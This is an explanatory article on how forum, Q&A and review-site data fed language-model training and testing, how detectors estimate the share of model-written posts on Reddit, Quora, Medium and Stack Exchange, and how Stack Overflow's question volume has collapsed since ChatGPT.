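# What happens to human-verified data sources when forums fill with model output

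## What made forums, question-and-answer sites and review sites valuable as human data?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a collection that can run to trillions of words, most of it from the public web. Forums such as Reddit, question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, and sites that publish customer reviews, such as Amazon and Yelp, make up a small part of the web. Developers have given them special attention because people wrote the text there and other people reacted to it in ways that a program can read. A Stack Overflow page, for example, includes the number of readers who approved of each answer, a kind of record that most web pages lack.

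Since late 2022, users have also posted model output, meaning text that a language model wrote, whether a person or a program posted it. Data that developers take to be human is contaminated when it contains unlabelled model output. How much this matters depends on what the sites originally supplied.

### The signals

The most common signal is the vote. A Reddit comment starts with a score of 1, and each upvote adds a point, which users call karma, while each downvote subtracts one. Stack Overflow, a site for programmers and the best-known member of the Stack Exchange network, also has votes, and it lets the person who asked a question mark one reply as the accepted answer. Its users earn reputation points when others vote for their posts, and enough points unlock privileges such as editing other people's posts. Volunteer moderators on both sites remove content that breaks the rules. Amazon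 labels a review "Verified Purchase" when its records show that the reviewer bought the product there. The label confirms the sale but not who wrote the review, which could be the customer, a hired writer or a program.

Developers treated these signals as free quality control because they would otherwise have had to pay people to read the posts. Voters had already read them for their own reasons, and on specialist boards many voters knew the subject.

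Model developers used signals from these sites to choose text for pretraining, to teach models which answers people prefer, and to build tests. The best-known examples date from 2019 to the mid-2020s, and most rely on posts from before 2023.

### Choosing text for pretraining

Reddit's votes gave OpenAI's researchers a way to filter web pages for training data. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly copies a large part of the public web and gives the copies away. Its August 2026 archive holds 2.14 billion pages, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026). But *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, reports that too much of Common Crawl was unintelligible and that filtering a full crawl by hand would have been exceptionally expensive. The researchers instead collected the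 pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, which they took as a rough sign that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". The resulting dataset, WebText, contains the linked pages, not the Reddit posts. It drew on 45 million links, none later than December 2017, and came to slightly more than 8 million documents.

OpenAI then used the same votes to help select pages from a much larger collection. More than 80% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read) for the successor model, GPT-3, came from Common Crawl, according to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025). To pick the better pages, the GPT-3 team trained a classifier with WebText, Wikipedia and books as examples of good text and raw Common Crawl as examples of the rest. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020),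 the classifier gave each page a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the team kept the page if a random draw from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9 exceeded 1 − *s*. The probability of keeping a page was therefore (2 − *s*)⁻⁹, which is 100% for a score of 1, about 42% for 0.9, under 3% for 0.5 and about 1 in 500 for 0. A page that no Reddit user had ever seen could therefore enter the training set because it resembled pages that Reddit users had upvoted.

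*Olmo 3* (2025) describes in full how the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, turned a web crawl into training data. The team began with 104 Common Crawl archives reaching to the end of 2024, which held some 252.6 billion documents. They stripped out the page code, then dropped spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, many of them duplicates because the crawler revisits the same sites. Removing exact copies cut the pool by two thirds, and removing near-copies and recurring headers and footers brought it down to 9.7 billion. The team used one classifier to sort these documents into 24 topics and another to score their quality. They then chose how much to take from each topic and quality tier, repeating the best pages up to seven times. Common Crawl supplied 76% of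 the 5.9 trillion tokens in the final mix.

The quality classifier in this recipe was trained partly on answers from the Reddit board "Explain Like I'm Five", which served as examples of good text. The Allen Institute team took that idea from *DataComp-LM* (2024), whose own classifier kept the top 10% of web documents. The other examples of good text were chatbot replies. None of the steps tests whether a person wrote a page, and a classifier trained on chatbot replies is unlikely to penalize model output.

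### Votes as human preferences

Pretraining produces a program that continues text, good or bad. To turn it into an assistant, developers commonly train a second model, called a preference model, to score answers, and then adjust the assistant towards answers that score highly. The preference model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one of them marked as better. If *r*(good) and *r*(bad) are the two scores, training minimises log(1 + e^(*r*(bad) − *r*(good))). This is large when the worse answer scores higher and shrinks towards zero as the better answer's lead grows. The formula is easy to compute, but marking the pairs takes a lot of human labour because someone has to read both answers.

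In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used votes to score answers from Stack Exchange. Each answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. An accepted answer with seven upvotes therefore scored 4, the same as an unaccepted answer with fifteen. Pairing answers with different scores yielded 5.8 million training pairs, at a time when sets of paid judgements typically ran from thousands to tens of thousands. When paid judgements were scarce, preference models did better if they had first been trained on forum data.

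For Reddit, Askell and colleagues labelled the comment with more upvotes as the better one. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford thought this was unreliable, because an early comment gets more readers, and so more votes, whatever its merit. Their Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits (topic boards), all on posts made before 2023. In it, one comment counts as preferred to another only if it was written later and has the higher score.

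That fixes the timing problem, but the Stanford team describe others that remain. The preferred comment may not be the more accurate one, since most comments cite no sources. The history board r/AskHistorians is an exception, because its moderators are strict and its readers expect citations. Reddit also displays scores publicly, and a high score attracts further votes, so a thousand upvotes are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions.

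Votes nonetheless carry real information, though more on some sites than others. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on 800,000 vote-based pairs from each of three sites. On RewardBench, a test of how well preference models pick the better answer, the Stack Exchange version scored 84.4, the Reddit version 77.0 and the Quora version 69.0. Pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone reached 83.3, although the test covers far more than mathematics, possibly because voters agree more reliably where an answer is right or wrong. As the training data grew to 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, the models got steadily better at spotting flawed answers, and the larger ones also got steadily better at recognising correct answers, but they did not improve steadily at predicting matters of taste. Such data is easy to get. Hugging Face's public *StackExchange Paired*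 dataset has more than 10 million entries.

### Forum answers as tests

Forums also supplied reference answers, which testers take to be human and correct and often need for scoring a language model's answers against. Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019), in *ELI5*, built a test of paragraph-length explanation from 272,000 questions on "Explain Like I'm Five". They kept a question only if it and at least one of its answers had scores of at least two, which in their view showed that somebody other than the author had read the thread and thought it appropriate. They used the highest-scoring answer as the reference and set aside 25,000 questions for testing.

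In a random sample of 500 top answers from the forum, 94.5% fully addressed the question. Human raters preferred the forum's answer to the best model's in 86% of comparisons, so in 2019 it was reasonable to treat the human answer as the target for models.

*HumanRankEval* (2024) sets a stricter standard and treats the voters' ranking as the correct one. It takes 7,000 questions from Stack Exchange and Stack Overflow, each with four answers that have at least five votes apiece, and measures how closely a model's ranking of the answers matches the voters'. Both designs assume that people wrote the answers and ranked them by voting.

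### Three meanings of "human-verified"

Sellers and users of this data often call it human-verified or something similar. In its marketing to AI developers, Stack Overflow advertises more than 58 million "human-generated" questions and answers with feedback from users and moderators. The label covers three separate claims: that a person wrote the text, that people checked it, and that the account belongs to a person.

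For example, someone on a programming forum asks why pandas, a Python library for handling tables, reads 03/04/2024 as 4 March when the file means 3 April. A reply correctly says to add `dayfirst=True` to the command that converts the dates. Here are three ways that reply could have come about.

| How the reply got there | A person wrote it | People checked it | The account belongs to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
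| An engineer who has shown the site her passport pastes in a chatbot's reply, and nobody votes on it | No | No | Yes |
| The owner of an anonymous account, opened that morning, types it from experience, and nobody votes on it | Yes | No | Yes, but nobody has shown it |
| A bot posts a chatbot's reply; nine readers try it and upvote it, and the asker accepts it | No | Yes | No |

The words are identical in every row, so a detector, which estimates from the wording alone whether a text is model output, could not tell the rows apart. Provenance would distinguish them, meaning the record of where a text came from, who or what wrote it, and when. Forums keep little of that record beyond the date and the account name. The votes in the middle column are also weaker evidence than they seem, since some voters have run the code and others just liked the tone.

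### Before and after November 2022

These sources always contained some automated, dishonest or mistaken posts. Askell and colleagues had to remove comments by bots from their Reddit data in 2021. Businesses paid for reviews long before chatbots could write them; in 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against a seller of weight-loss pills who had paid a website to post favourable reviews on Amazon. Text that people had both written and checked could still be wrong. *Can ChatGPT replace StackOverflow?* (2023) cites a 2018 analysis in which 31% of the code examples in Stack Overflow answers misused the software they called on, and a 2016 one in which most examples would not compile. Failure to compile is weaker evidence of error, because people often post fragments that they never meant to run alone.

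OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and researchers commonly use that month as the dividing line. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024), for example, counts 212,775 questions with accepted answers from before the release and 157,187 from after it. Language models could write passable posts earlier, but few people had access to one, and a paid reviewer had to write each review. After the release, anyone could generate a fluent paragraph on any subject for free.

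Researchers can fairly easily separate a forum's answers from before and after chatbots became common, because the site stamps each answer with its posting date. Web crawls are harder to divide this way, since the crawler records when it copied a page, and the page may be much older. *Olmo 3* kept the most recent of near-identical copies. A page dated December 2024 in such a collection may hold an answer from 2011 or one that a chatbot wrote that week.

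## How much of these sites is now written by models?

Researchers use detectors to estimate how much of these sites is written by models, because a posting date shows only whether a chatbot could have written an answer, and users who paste in model output rarely say so. For Reddit, the estimates range from about 1% of comments in 2024 to 13% of long posts in 2026. For Quora and the blogging site Medium, they had already reached about 40% in late 2024. The reliability of these estimates depends mostly on the detectors' errors.

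### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because chatbots tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Fast-DetectGPT, which Guangsheng Bao and colleagues published in 2024, uses a small language model to calculate the probability of every possible next word at each point in the text. It then compares the word the writer used with the words the model would typically have produced.

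Suppose a text reads "She took the bread out of the", and the model gives "oven" a probability of 70%, "toaster" 20% and "freezer" 10%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. If the model chose the word itself, the logarithm would average −0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.70. "Oven" is therefore 0.6 standard deviations above the average, and "freezer" is 2.1 below it. Fast-DetectGPT does this for the whole text:

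*d* = (*L* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *L* is the sum of the log probabilities of the words in the text, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation that *L* would have if the model had picked each word, given the words before it. A high *d* suggests that a model wrote the text.

Short texts are hard to judge because *L* − *μ* grows in proportion to the number of words, while *σ* grows only with the square root of that number. If a chatbot's words beat the average by 0.2 standard deviations each, a 25-word reply has a *d* of 1, which a person could easily reach by luck, and a 400-word reply has a *d* of 4. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of Binoculars, another detector that works from predictability. Among texts of 11 to 50 words, it flagged 97% of the model-written ones but also 18% of the human ones. Above 50 words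 it made almost no mistakes.

Other detectors learn from examples to tell human writing from model output. Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, further trained a small, freely available language model on human writing, human writing edited by a model, and model output. It released the result as Open Pangram, which scores each text from 0 (human) to 1 (model output). Such a classifier can pick up habits that nobody thought to list, but it learns them from the output of particular models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found that Open Pangram was nearly perfect on test passages from the same collection as its training data. It caught 72% of the model output in RAID, a benchmark that consists largely of text from 2023-era models.

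With either type of detector, the researcher has to choose a score threshold for flagging a text. A lower threshold catches more model output but also flags more human text by mistake. This choice can affect the estimate as much as the choice of detector. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran Fast-DetectGPT on Reddit and flagged only texts with at least a 99% probability of being model output, according to the program. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled their estimate of how much was model-written.

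### From flagged share to prevalence

The flagged share combines the model output that the detector caught with the human text that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists have long used the same correction to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

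Suppose a detector flags 5% of a forum's answers and catches 80% of model output. If its false positive rate is 1%, the estimated share of answers written by models is 4/79, or 5.1%. A 3% rate cuts the estimate roughly in half, to 2/77, or 2.6%, and a 5% rate cuts it to zero.

The false positive rate hardly matters on a site where the detector flags 40% of posts. If the detector catches 80% of model output, estimated prevalence is 49% with a false positive rate of 1% and 48% with a rate of 3%. The detection rate matters far more. If the detector catches only 60% of model output, the estimate rises from 49% to 66%.

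Where model output is rare, the estimate is only as accurate as the false positive rate, and a rate measured on one kind of text may not hold for another. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark, then ran it on web pages that Common Crawl had copied before 2022, when hardly anyone was publishing model output. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have triggered the detector more than the writing did.

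Running a detector on old text from the same source is the best check available, since nearly everything it flags there is a mistake. But if people have since picked up chatbots' phrasing, detectors will wrongly flag more human text from today than from 2021.

### The web as a whole

For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram, an AI-text detector, on 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl archives. It flagged about 1% of the .com pages from 2021 and 2022, which is roughly its false positive rate on these pages. By July 2026 it flagged 10% of all pages. Subtracting the 1% and assuming a detection rate of 80% gives a prevalence of about 11%.

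Many pages in a crawl are too old for a chatbot to have written them. Of the July 2026 pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% were flagged. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date, and the Pew Research Center acknowledges that these are not a random subset. News sites and blogs probably date their pages more often than shops do.

Dolezal and colleagues reached the same figure with a different method. They sampled pages that the Internet Archive first saved in each month from August 2022 to May 2025. They kept English pages whose longest paragraph had at least 100 words and ran that paragraph through Pangram's commercial detector. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of the pages as model output or human text written with some help from a model. The archive sometimes first saves a page years after its publication, so some of the sampled pages were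 probably old, which would make the true share among newly published pages higher.

Graphite, a marketing firm, made a stronger claim in the title of its 2025 study, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*. The study looked at newly published English articles, a narrower group than web pages. According to Visokay and colleagues, Graphite found that the AI-written share rose sharply at first, then stayed roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026.

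Visokay and colleagues' own estimate is much higher than Pew's, although both used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 archives and added Binoculars as a second detector for English. Their statistical model works like the correction above but lets the error rates vary with language, length and type of site. They estimate that in August 2026, 24% of all pages and 33% of English-only pages contained text that a language model wrote or edited. Pew's figure for English a month earlier was 10%.

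The correction can't account for a threefold gap. If Open Pangram caught 72% of model output, as it did on RAID, it must have flagged about 27% of Visokay and colleagues' English-only pages. It flagged 10% of Pew's, so most of the gap existed before the correction. Visokay and colleagues used a looser threshold, as their 4.5% false positive rate on old English pages shows. They also dropped pages with under 500 characters of main text and removed menus and other boilerplate. Pew used Common Crawl's text files, which usually keep the menus. A model-written article between a human-written menu and footer may well score below Pew's threshold. Pew got similar totals when it checked a sample with Pangram's commercial detector, but that detector read the same files, so the menus could have lowered its scores too.

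The 33% figure is probably more accurate for pages with a substantial amount of text, but neither figure applies to forums. Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. In the top group, which includes WordPress.org, Vimeo and Yahoo, 11.6% of pages contained model output. Among the least-linked sites, mostly small businesses and personal pages, the share was 27.5%. We can't tell from these shares how much of a forum is model output.

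### Quora, Medium and Reddit up to 2024

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, collected about 2.4 million posts from Medium, Quora and Reddit, the earliest from January 2022. They trained a detector on millions of human-written and model-written texts, including pre-2022 posts from the three sites and versions of those posts rewritten by language models. Its accuracy was 97.9% on held-out texts from the same collection, compared with 62% to 73% for eight simpler measures of predictability.

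They also published a false positive rate for each site, so the correction can be applied. They did not give a detection rate for real posts, so the last two columns below show the result under an optimistic assumption and a more cautious one.

| Site | Flagged, January 2022 | Flagged, end of study | False positive rate | Prevalence if the detector catches 95% | Prevalence if it catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
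| Quora (answers) | 2.06% | 38.95% (October 2024) | 1.36% | 40% | 48% |
| Medium (articles) | 1.77% | 37.03% (October 2024) | 1.82% | 38% | 45% |
| Reddit (comments) | 1.31% | 2.45% (July 2024) | 1.70% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

No plausible false positive rate could bring the Quora and Medium estimates down to a few per cent, but the Reddit estimate is less secure. The detector flagged 2.06% of Quora answers in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT was released, which is 0.7 percentage points above its measured false positive rate there. An error of that size on Reddit would either reduce the estimate to zero or double it. Sun and colleagues' data support the claim that model output was rare in Reddit comments in mid-2024, but they aren't precise enough to show how rare.

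Model output was also unevenly spread among authors. On Medium, the detector flagged an average of 54% of articles by writers with at most a thousand followers, but usually under 25% of articles by writers with large followings.

La Cava and colleagues collected 38 million comments and 4 million opening posts from 2022 to 2024 across 51 large subreddits of different kinds. They discarded anything under 250 tokens, a little under 200 words, which left about a quarter of the comments and half of the posts. With their strict threshold, they found little model output on most boards. The highest monthly shares among comments were 8.5% on r/teenagers in February 2023, and 7.7% on r/malefashionadvice and 6.3% on r/askscience in July 2023. On r/politics the share never passed 1.3%, and boards about suicide and mental health had hardly any.

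Even at the peak, only about 2% of users on average had posted comments that the detector flagged as model-written, and it flagged between 10% and 40% of what those users wrote.

The r/teenagers figure is doubtful. Fast-DetectGPT was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT came out. When the researchers read some of them, they found repetitive text without punctuation, which they attributed to older, cruder text generators. A simpler explanation is that people wrote these comments. The detector measures how predictable text is, so it is liable to flag repetitive human writing too. La Cava and colleagues report no false positive rate for their boards, so nobody can correct for this.

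The same doubt applies to part of their comparison of votes. They made 102 comparisons between the scores of flagged and unflagged comments from the same board and month. In 76 they found no consistent difference, and in 25 of the other 26 the flagged comments scored higher. Seven of those 25 come from r/teenagers. Differences were also rare for opening posts, but there the flagged posts more often scored lower. On Medium, Sun and colleagues found that articles they classified as human-written drew more likes and comments. Overall, Reddit voters did not penalise comments that looked like model output, at least up to 2024.

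### Reddit in 2026

The most recent figures come from Pangram itself. In April 2026 it released a browser extension that checks posts as the user scrolls past them, and it invited users to share the results. By the account of PPC Land, a marketing news site, the company's first report covers 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words from Reddit, Medium, LinkedIn, Substack and X. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* breaks down the share that the detector judged to be entirely model output:

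| Site | 50 to 250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

On Reddit, the detector judged 98.1% of replies to be human, but 11.6% of opening posts to be model output. Even at equal length, an opening post was about five times as likely as a reply to be judged model output, so the greater length of opening posts doesn't explain the difference. Pangram says this is because Reddit's spam rules catch accounts that post automated replies in bulk but miss people who occasionally post a long text. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* points to another reason, which is that companies promote their products on Reddit because AI search tools draw on it.

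Replies matter more for the datasets that developers have built from Reddit. The answers in ELI5 and the comments in the Stanford preference pairs are all replies, so if Pangram's figure is right, a similar dataset from 2026 would still be overwhelmingly human-written. But the figure leaves out replies under 50 words, and model-written comments are hard to detect. The detector used in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) could not reliably recognise them.

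Pangram's sample is also unusual because it contains what users of the extension saw, and people who install an AI detector are not typical readers. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told 404 Media that the figures are probably a lower bound, because these people are more likely to mute or block accounts that post model output. That is plausible for feeds full of accounts the reader has chosen, such as LinkedIn's, but less clearly so for a subreddit, where everyone sees much the same threads.

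Pangram's sampling of what people see may also explain why its figures for Medium in 2026 are lower than Sun and colleagues' figure for late 2024. Readers mostly see popular writers, and on Medium the detector flagged popular writers less often. Sun and colleagues' sampling is more relevant to a company that scrapes the whole site, because it counts an article that nobody read as much as one that thousands did.

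### Stack Exchange

In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on about 230,000 Stack Exchange answers from 30 November 2022 to 8 April 2023, the first four months of ChatGPT. They flagged the 3.6% of answers that the detector rated more than 90% likely to be model output.

That figure is reported without a false positive rate, which matters a great deal when the figure is this low. If the detector catches 80% of model-written text, the true share would be 3.3% with a false positive rate of 1%, and 0.8% with a rate of 3%.

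A comparison between communities is more convincing than the total. Eighteen communities in the network banned model-written answers during those months. Before the bans, the flagged share was about the same in these communities as in the others. Afterwards it dropped sharply in the communities with a ban and rose slightly in the rest. A constant false positive rate could not produce that gap, so at least some of the flagged answers must have been model output.

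The drop in the flagged share could have happened even if users kept pasting in chatbot answers just as often, because moderators were deleting suspected ones with the help of detectors. The reason for the drop doesn't matter to someone who collects the answers later, as long as the moderators deleted the right ones.

### Edited text

Much of the text on these sites mixes human and model writing. A user may write an answer and ask a chatbot to fix the grammar, or ask for a draft and rewrite half of it. Studies count such text differently. Pangram's 41% for long LinkedIn posts covers only posts that its detector judged to be entirely model output. Dolezal and colleagues' 35% and the estimate by Visokay and colleagues both include text that a model had helped with.

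According to PPC Land, Pangram judged 23.9% of articles on X to be entirely model output and another 22.9% to be a mixture of human and model writing. The reported share could therefore be 24% or 47%, depending on whether it includes mixed articles.

The estimates also depend on the type of detector. Visokay and colleagues tested Open Pangram and Binoculars on 258 English texts that volunteers had written with current language models. Open Pangram flagged 94% of them and Binoculars 34%. Binoculars relies on how predictable a text is, and a person's edits make it less predictable. Open Pangram is a classifier trained on edited text, so it can still detect the style. La Cava and colleagues used Fast-DetectGPT, which also relies on predictability, so they probably missed most of the Reddit comments that people had written with a chatbot's help. Their low figures are better read as estimates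 of how much text people pasted in unedited.

Whether text edited by a model should count as model-written depends on the purpose. A chatbot's grammar check doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether an answer about pandas draws on a person's experience, but someone studying how people write would have to discard that answer.

### Who does the measuring

Several firms that publish these figures, including Pangram, sell detectors, and they can expect more customers the more model output there seems to be. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Pangram raised nine million dollars from a venture capital firm in July 2026, the month it published its social media figures. Dolezal and colleagues paid for Pangram's detector with a research grant from the company, but say they applied for the grant only after their own tests had led them to choose that detector.

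Madeleine Lambert, the marketing director of Originality.ai, another detection company, published a study of Reddit posts. She searched for 50 unrelated nouns and took up to ten posts of at least 50 words for each, which gave her 497 posts from 2025. The company's detector flagged 73 of them, or 14.7%. The share in 2024 was 13%, so she reports a 13% increase. But with 497 posts, chance can move the result by three points in either direction, so the study gives no evidence of an increase. The 14.7% figure is still plausible, since it is close to Pangram's 11.6% for opening posts and compatible with a share of 1% or 2% among replies.

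Pangram has done better in outside tests. The company says its detector wrongly flags one human text in 10,000. Visokay and colleagues ran a later version, Pangram 4, on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two, which matches the advertised rate. The company did not choose the pages, but they were not forum comments.

On the RAID benchmark, Open Pangram caught 72% of the AI-written texts. Pangram 4 missed 4% of those and 36% of the rest, so it caught about 87% overall. If the version in the browser extension performs about as well, correcting for missed texts raises the AI-written share of long Reddit posts from 13% to 15%. On this evidence, Pangram's figures for the posts it scanned are more likely to be slightly too low than too high, even though the company has an interest in a high number.

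## Are people still asking and answering questions in public?

A forum with little model output is still a poor source of new human text if people stop posting there. People have nearly stopped posting on Stack Overflow, which received 969 new questions in September 2026, down from 207,169 in March 2014, its busiest month. On Reddit, people seem to ask for advice about as often as they did before ChatGPT.

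### Stack Overflow's question counts

The figures come from a query that anyone can run on the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public copy of the network's database. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives the counts as they stood in late October 2026:

| Month | New questions | Share of the 2014 peak |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 207,169 | 100% |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 | 53% |
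| December 2024 | 17,915 | 9% |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | 2% |
| June 2026 | 1,705 | 0.8% |
| September 2026 | 969 | 0.5% |

The query counts only questions that have not been deleted, so its results change over time. PPC Land reported 1,442 questions for July 2026, but by late October the same query returned 1,175. Questions from 2014 have had twelve years to be deleted and the latest ones only weeks, so the true fall is probably a little steeper than the table suggests.

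Stack Overflow had lost almost half of its peak volume before ChatGPT came out. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* points to the rise of video and to developers moving, from about 2020, to Discord and Telegram groups, where asking was more relaxed. Others blame Stack Overflow's habit of quickly closing questions as duplicates and its harsh tone towards beginners. These are reasonable explanations for the slow decline between March 2014 and November 2022, which averaged about 7% a year, but they don't explain the decline since then, which has averaged about 71% a year.

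The fall has also sped up. The count dropped by 77% during 2025 and by another 77% in the first nine months of 2026. Meanwhile, Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of respondents to the company's annual survey used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The share using agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps without a person directing each one, rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026. Programmers have nothing to ask when an agent reads the error message and tries a fix itself.

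Stack Overflow disputed claims of its death in a blog post on 29 October 2026, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow: 'Reports of Our Death are Greatly Exaggerated'* (2026). The company's senior vice-president of community argued that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. In the 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, but developers also reported asking more advanced questions and using the site to check what an AI had told them. According to the post, besides running the public site, the company sells a knowledge system to businesses and licenses its data to AI developers. A new service, still in beta, lets agents exchange and verify solutions.

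The survey received more than 30,000 responses from 169 countries, according to *Stack Overflow survey finds developers wary of AI tools* (Salivio, 2026). But its respondents still have some connection to Stack Overflow, so it probably undercounts people who have left for good.

### Fewer hard questions too

The company is right that the remaining questions are harder. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, sampled 54,600 Python questions posted between November 2020 and November 2025 and had a language model grade them as basic, intermediate or advanced. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT's release to 6.7% three years after it, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The easy questions disappeared mainly from subjects the site already covered heavily, which language models had therefore seen most often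 in training.

The difficulty grades are rough. Four trained people graded 324 questions to provide a standard for the model, and all four agreed on only 124. A cruder measure, the number of branches and loops in posted code, also rose, but by only about 5% across 13 languages. The shift towards harder questions is probably real, but the exact shares are less certain.

If the Python shares apply to the whole site, Stack Overflow received about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,200 in December 2025, a fall of 86%. Advanced questions may well make up a larger proportion of the total, as the company reports. The European's *Complex questions still need people, not machines, researchers find* suggests that the quality of training data may improve if the remaining questions are more complex. That would hold for the average question, but developers would still be asking far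 fewer advanced ones.

### What the first studies found

Within months of ChatGPT's release, economists and information researchers began to measure its effect on Stack Overflow. The site was already shrinking, so they needed a comparison. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, compared Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. The paper also used mathematics forums for comparison, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell 16% relative to those sites. In the version published in 2024, the estimate was 25%.

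Other estimates differ. Xue and colleagues estimated an average decline of 14% on Stack Overflow, after reporting 2.6% in an earlier conference paper. Gao and Hahn found a decline of about 8% across 17 advice boards on Reddit. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found a significant fall on Stack Overflow up to March 2023 but none in Reddit's developer communities.

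### Advice boards on Reddit

Hazem Ibrahim and Yasir Zaki of New York University Abu Dhabi suspected that some of this disagreement came from the comparisons the studies used. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, they compared monthly posts in 26 boards where people ask for practical advice, such as r/legaladvice, r/personalfinance and r/techsupport, with those in 90 hobby boards, such as r/knitting and r/houseplants, where people mostly share projects and photographs that a chatbot can't replace.

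Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in one group and subtracts the change in the other:

effect = (advice after − advice before) − (hobby after − hobby before)

Each term is the average logarithm of monthly posts, so the result is roughly a percentage change. Suppose an advice board goes from 1,000 posts a month to 900 while a hobby board goes from 500 to 450. Both have lost 10%, so the estimated effect is zero, and whatever reduced posting seems to have done so across Reddit. If the hobby board had stayed at 500, the method would attribute the 10% fall to something that affected only advice boards.

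Ibrahim and Zaki compared December 2021 through May 2022 with the same six months a year later to control for seasonal swings. Posts to advice boards rose 5.1% relative to hobby boards. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%, so the data are compatible with no change or a small fall, but not with an 8% fall.

This method works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates, going back to 2017, as if ChatGPT had come out on each of them. ChatGPT's true effect at these placebo dates is zero, so any effect measured then must come from the boards' existing trends or from chance.

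The placebo results for the advice boards averaged almost exactly zero, which supports the comparison. But individual results ranged from a fall of 12% to a rise of 10%, so an estimate of a few per cent on Reddit can easily be drift. This applies to the study's own estimate of a 5.1% increase, which the study doesn't treat as real.

Six boards for casual curiosity, including r/explainlikeimfive and r/AskHistorians, show how misleading an estimate without this check can be. Their posts fell 18.3% relative to hobby boards after ChatGPT's release (p = 0.002), but the average fall at the placebo dates was 17.9%. These boards had been losing nearly a fifth of their posts a year, relative to hobby boards, since at least 2017, so the fall after the release is weak evidence that people had taken their questions to the chatbot. Boards for emotional support were gaining about 11% a year. Comparing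 the two types would have shown a gap of about 26% in an ordinary year, as large as the biggest published estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

The steady decline of the curiosity boards matters more to AI developers than to the dispute about ChatGPT. Developers have used answers from r/explainlikeimfive in tests and to choose text for pretraining, and the supply of those answers was already shrinking before chatbots could have been the cause.

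### How far the Reddit result reaches

The placebo dates weaken Gao and Hahn's estimate more than any other earlier estimate. Gao and Hahn studied the same kind of board on the same site and compared each board with itself a year earlier, so a trend that was already under way would look like an effect of ChatGPT.

The case against the Stack Overflow studies is much weaker. Ibrahim and Zaki write that no earlier study used a comparison group from the same months that AI could not easily replace. That seems unfair to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, whose Chinese, Russian and mathematical sites were meant to be such a group. The real weakness of their comparison is that the sites are separate businesses, so a change that affected only Stack Overflow, such as a new moderation policy, would count as an effect of ChatGPT. But some users of the comparison sites surely switched to ChatGPT too, which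 would make the estimate too low. The placebo dates measure drift between Reddit boards, not between Stack Overflow and other sites. Whatever the right figure for early 2023, the question counts since then leave little doubt that the fall was real.

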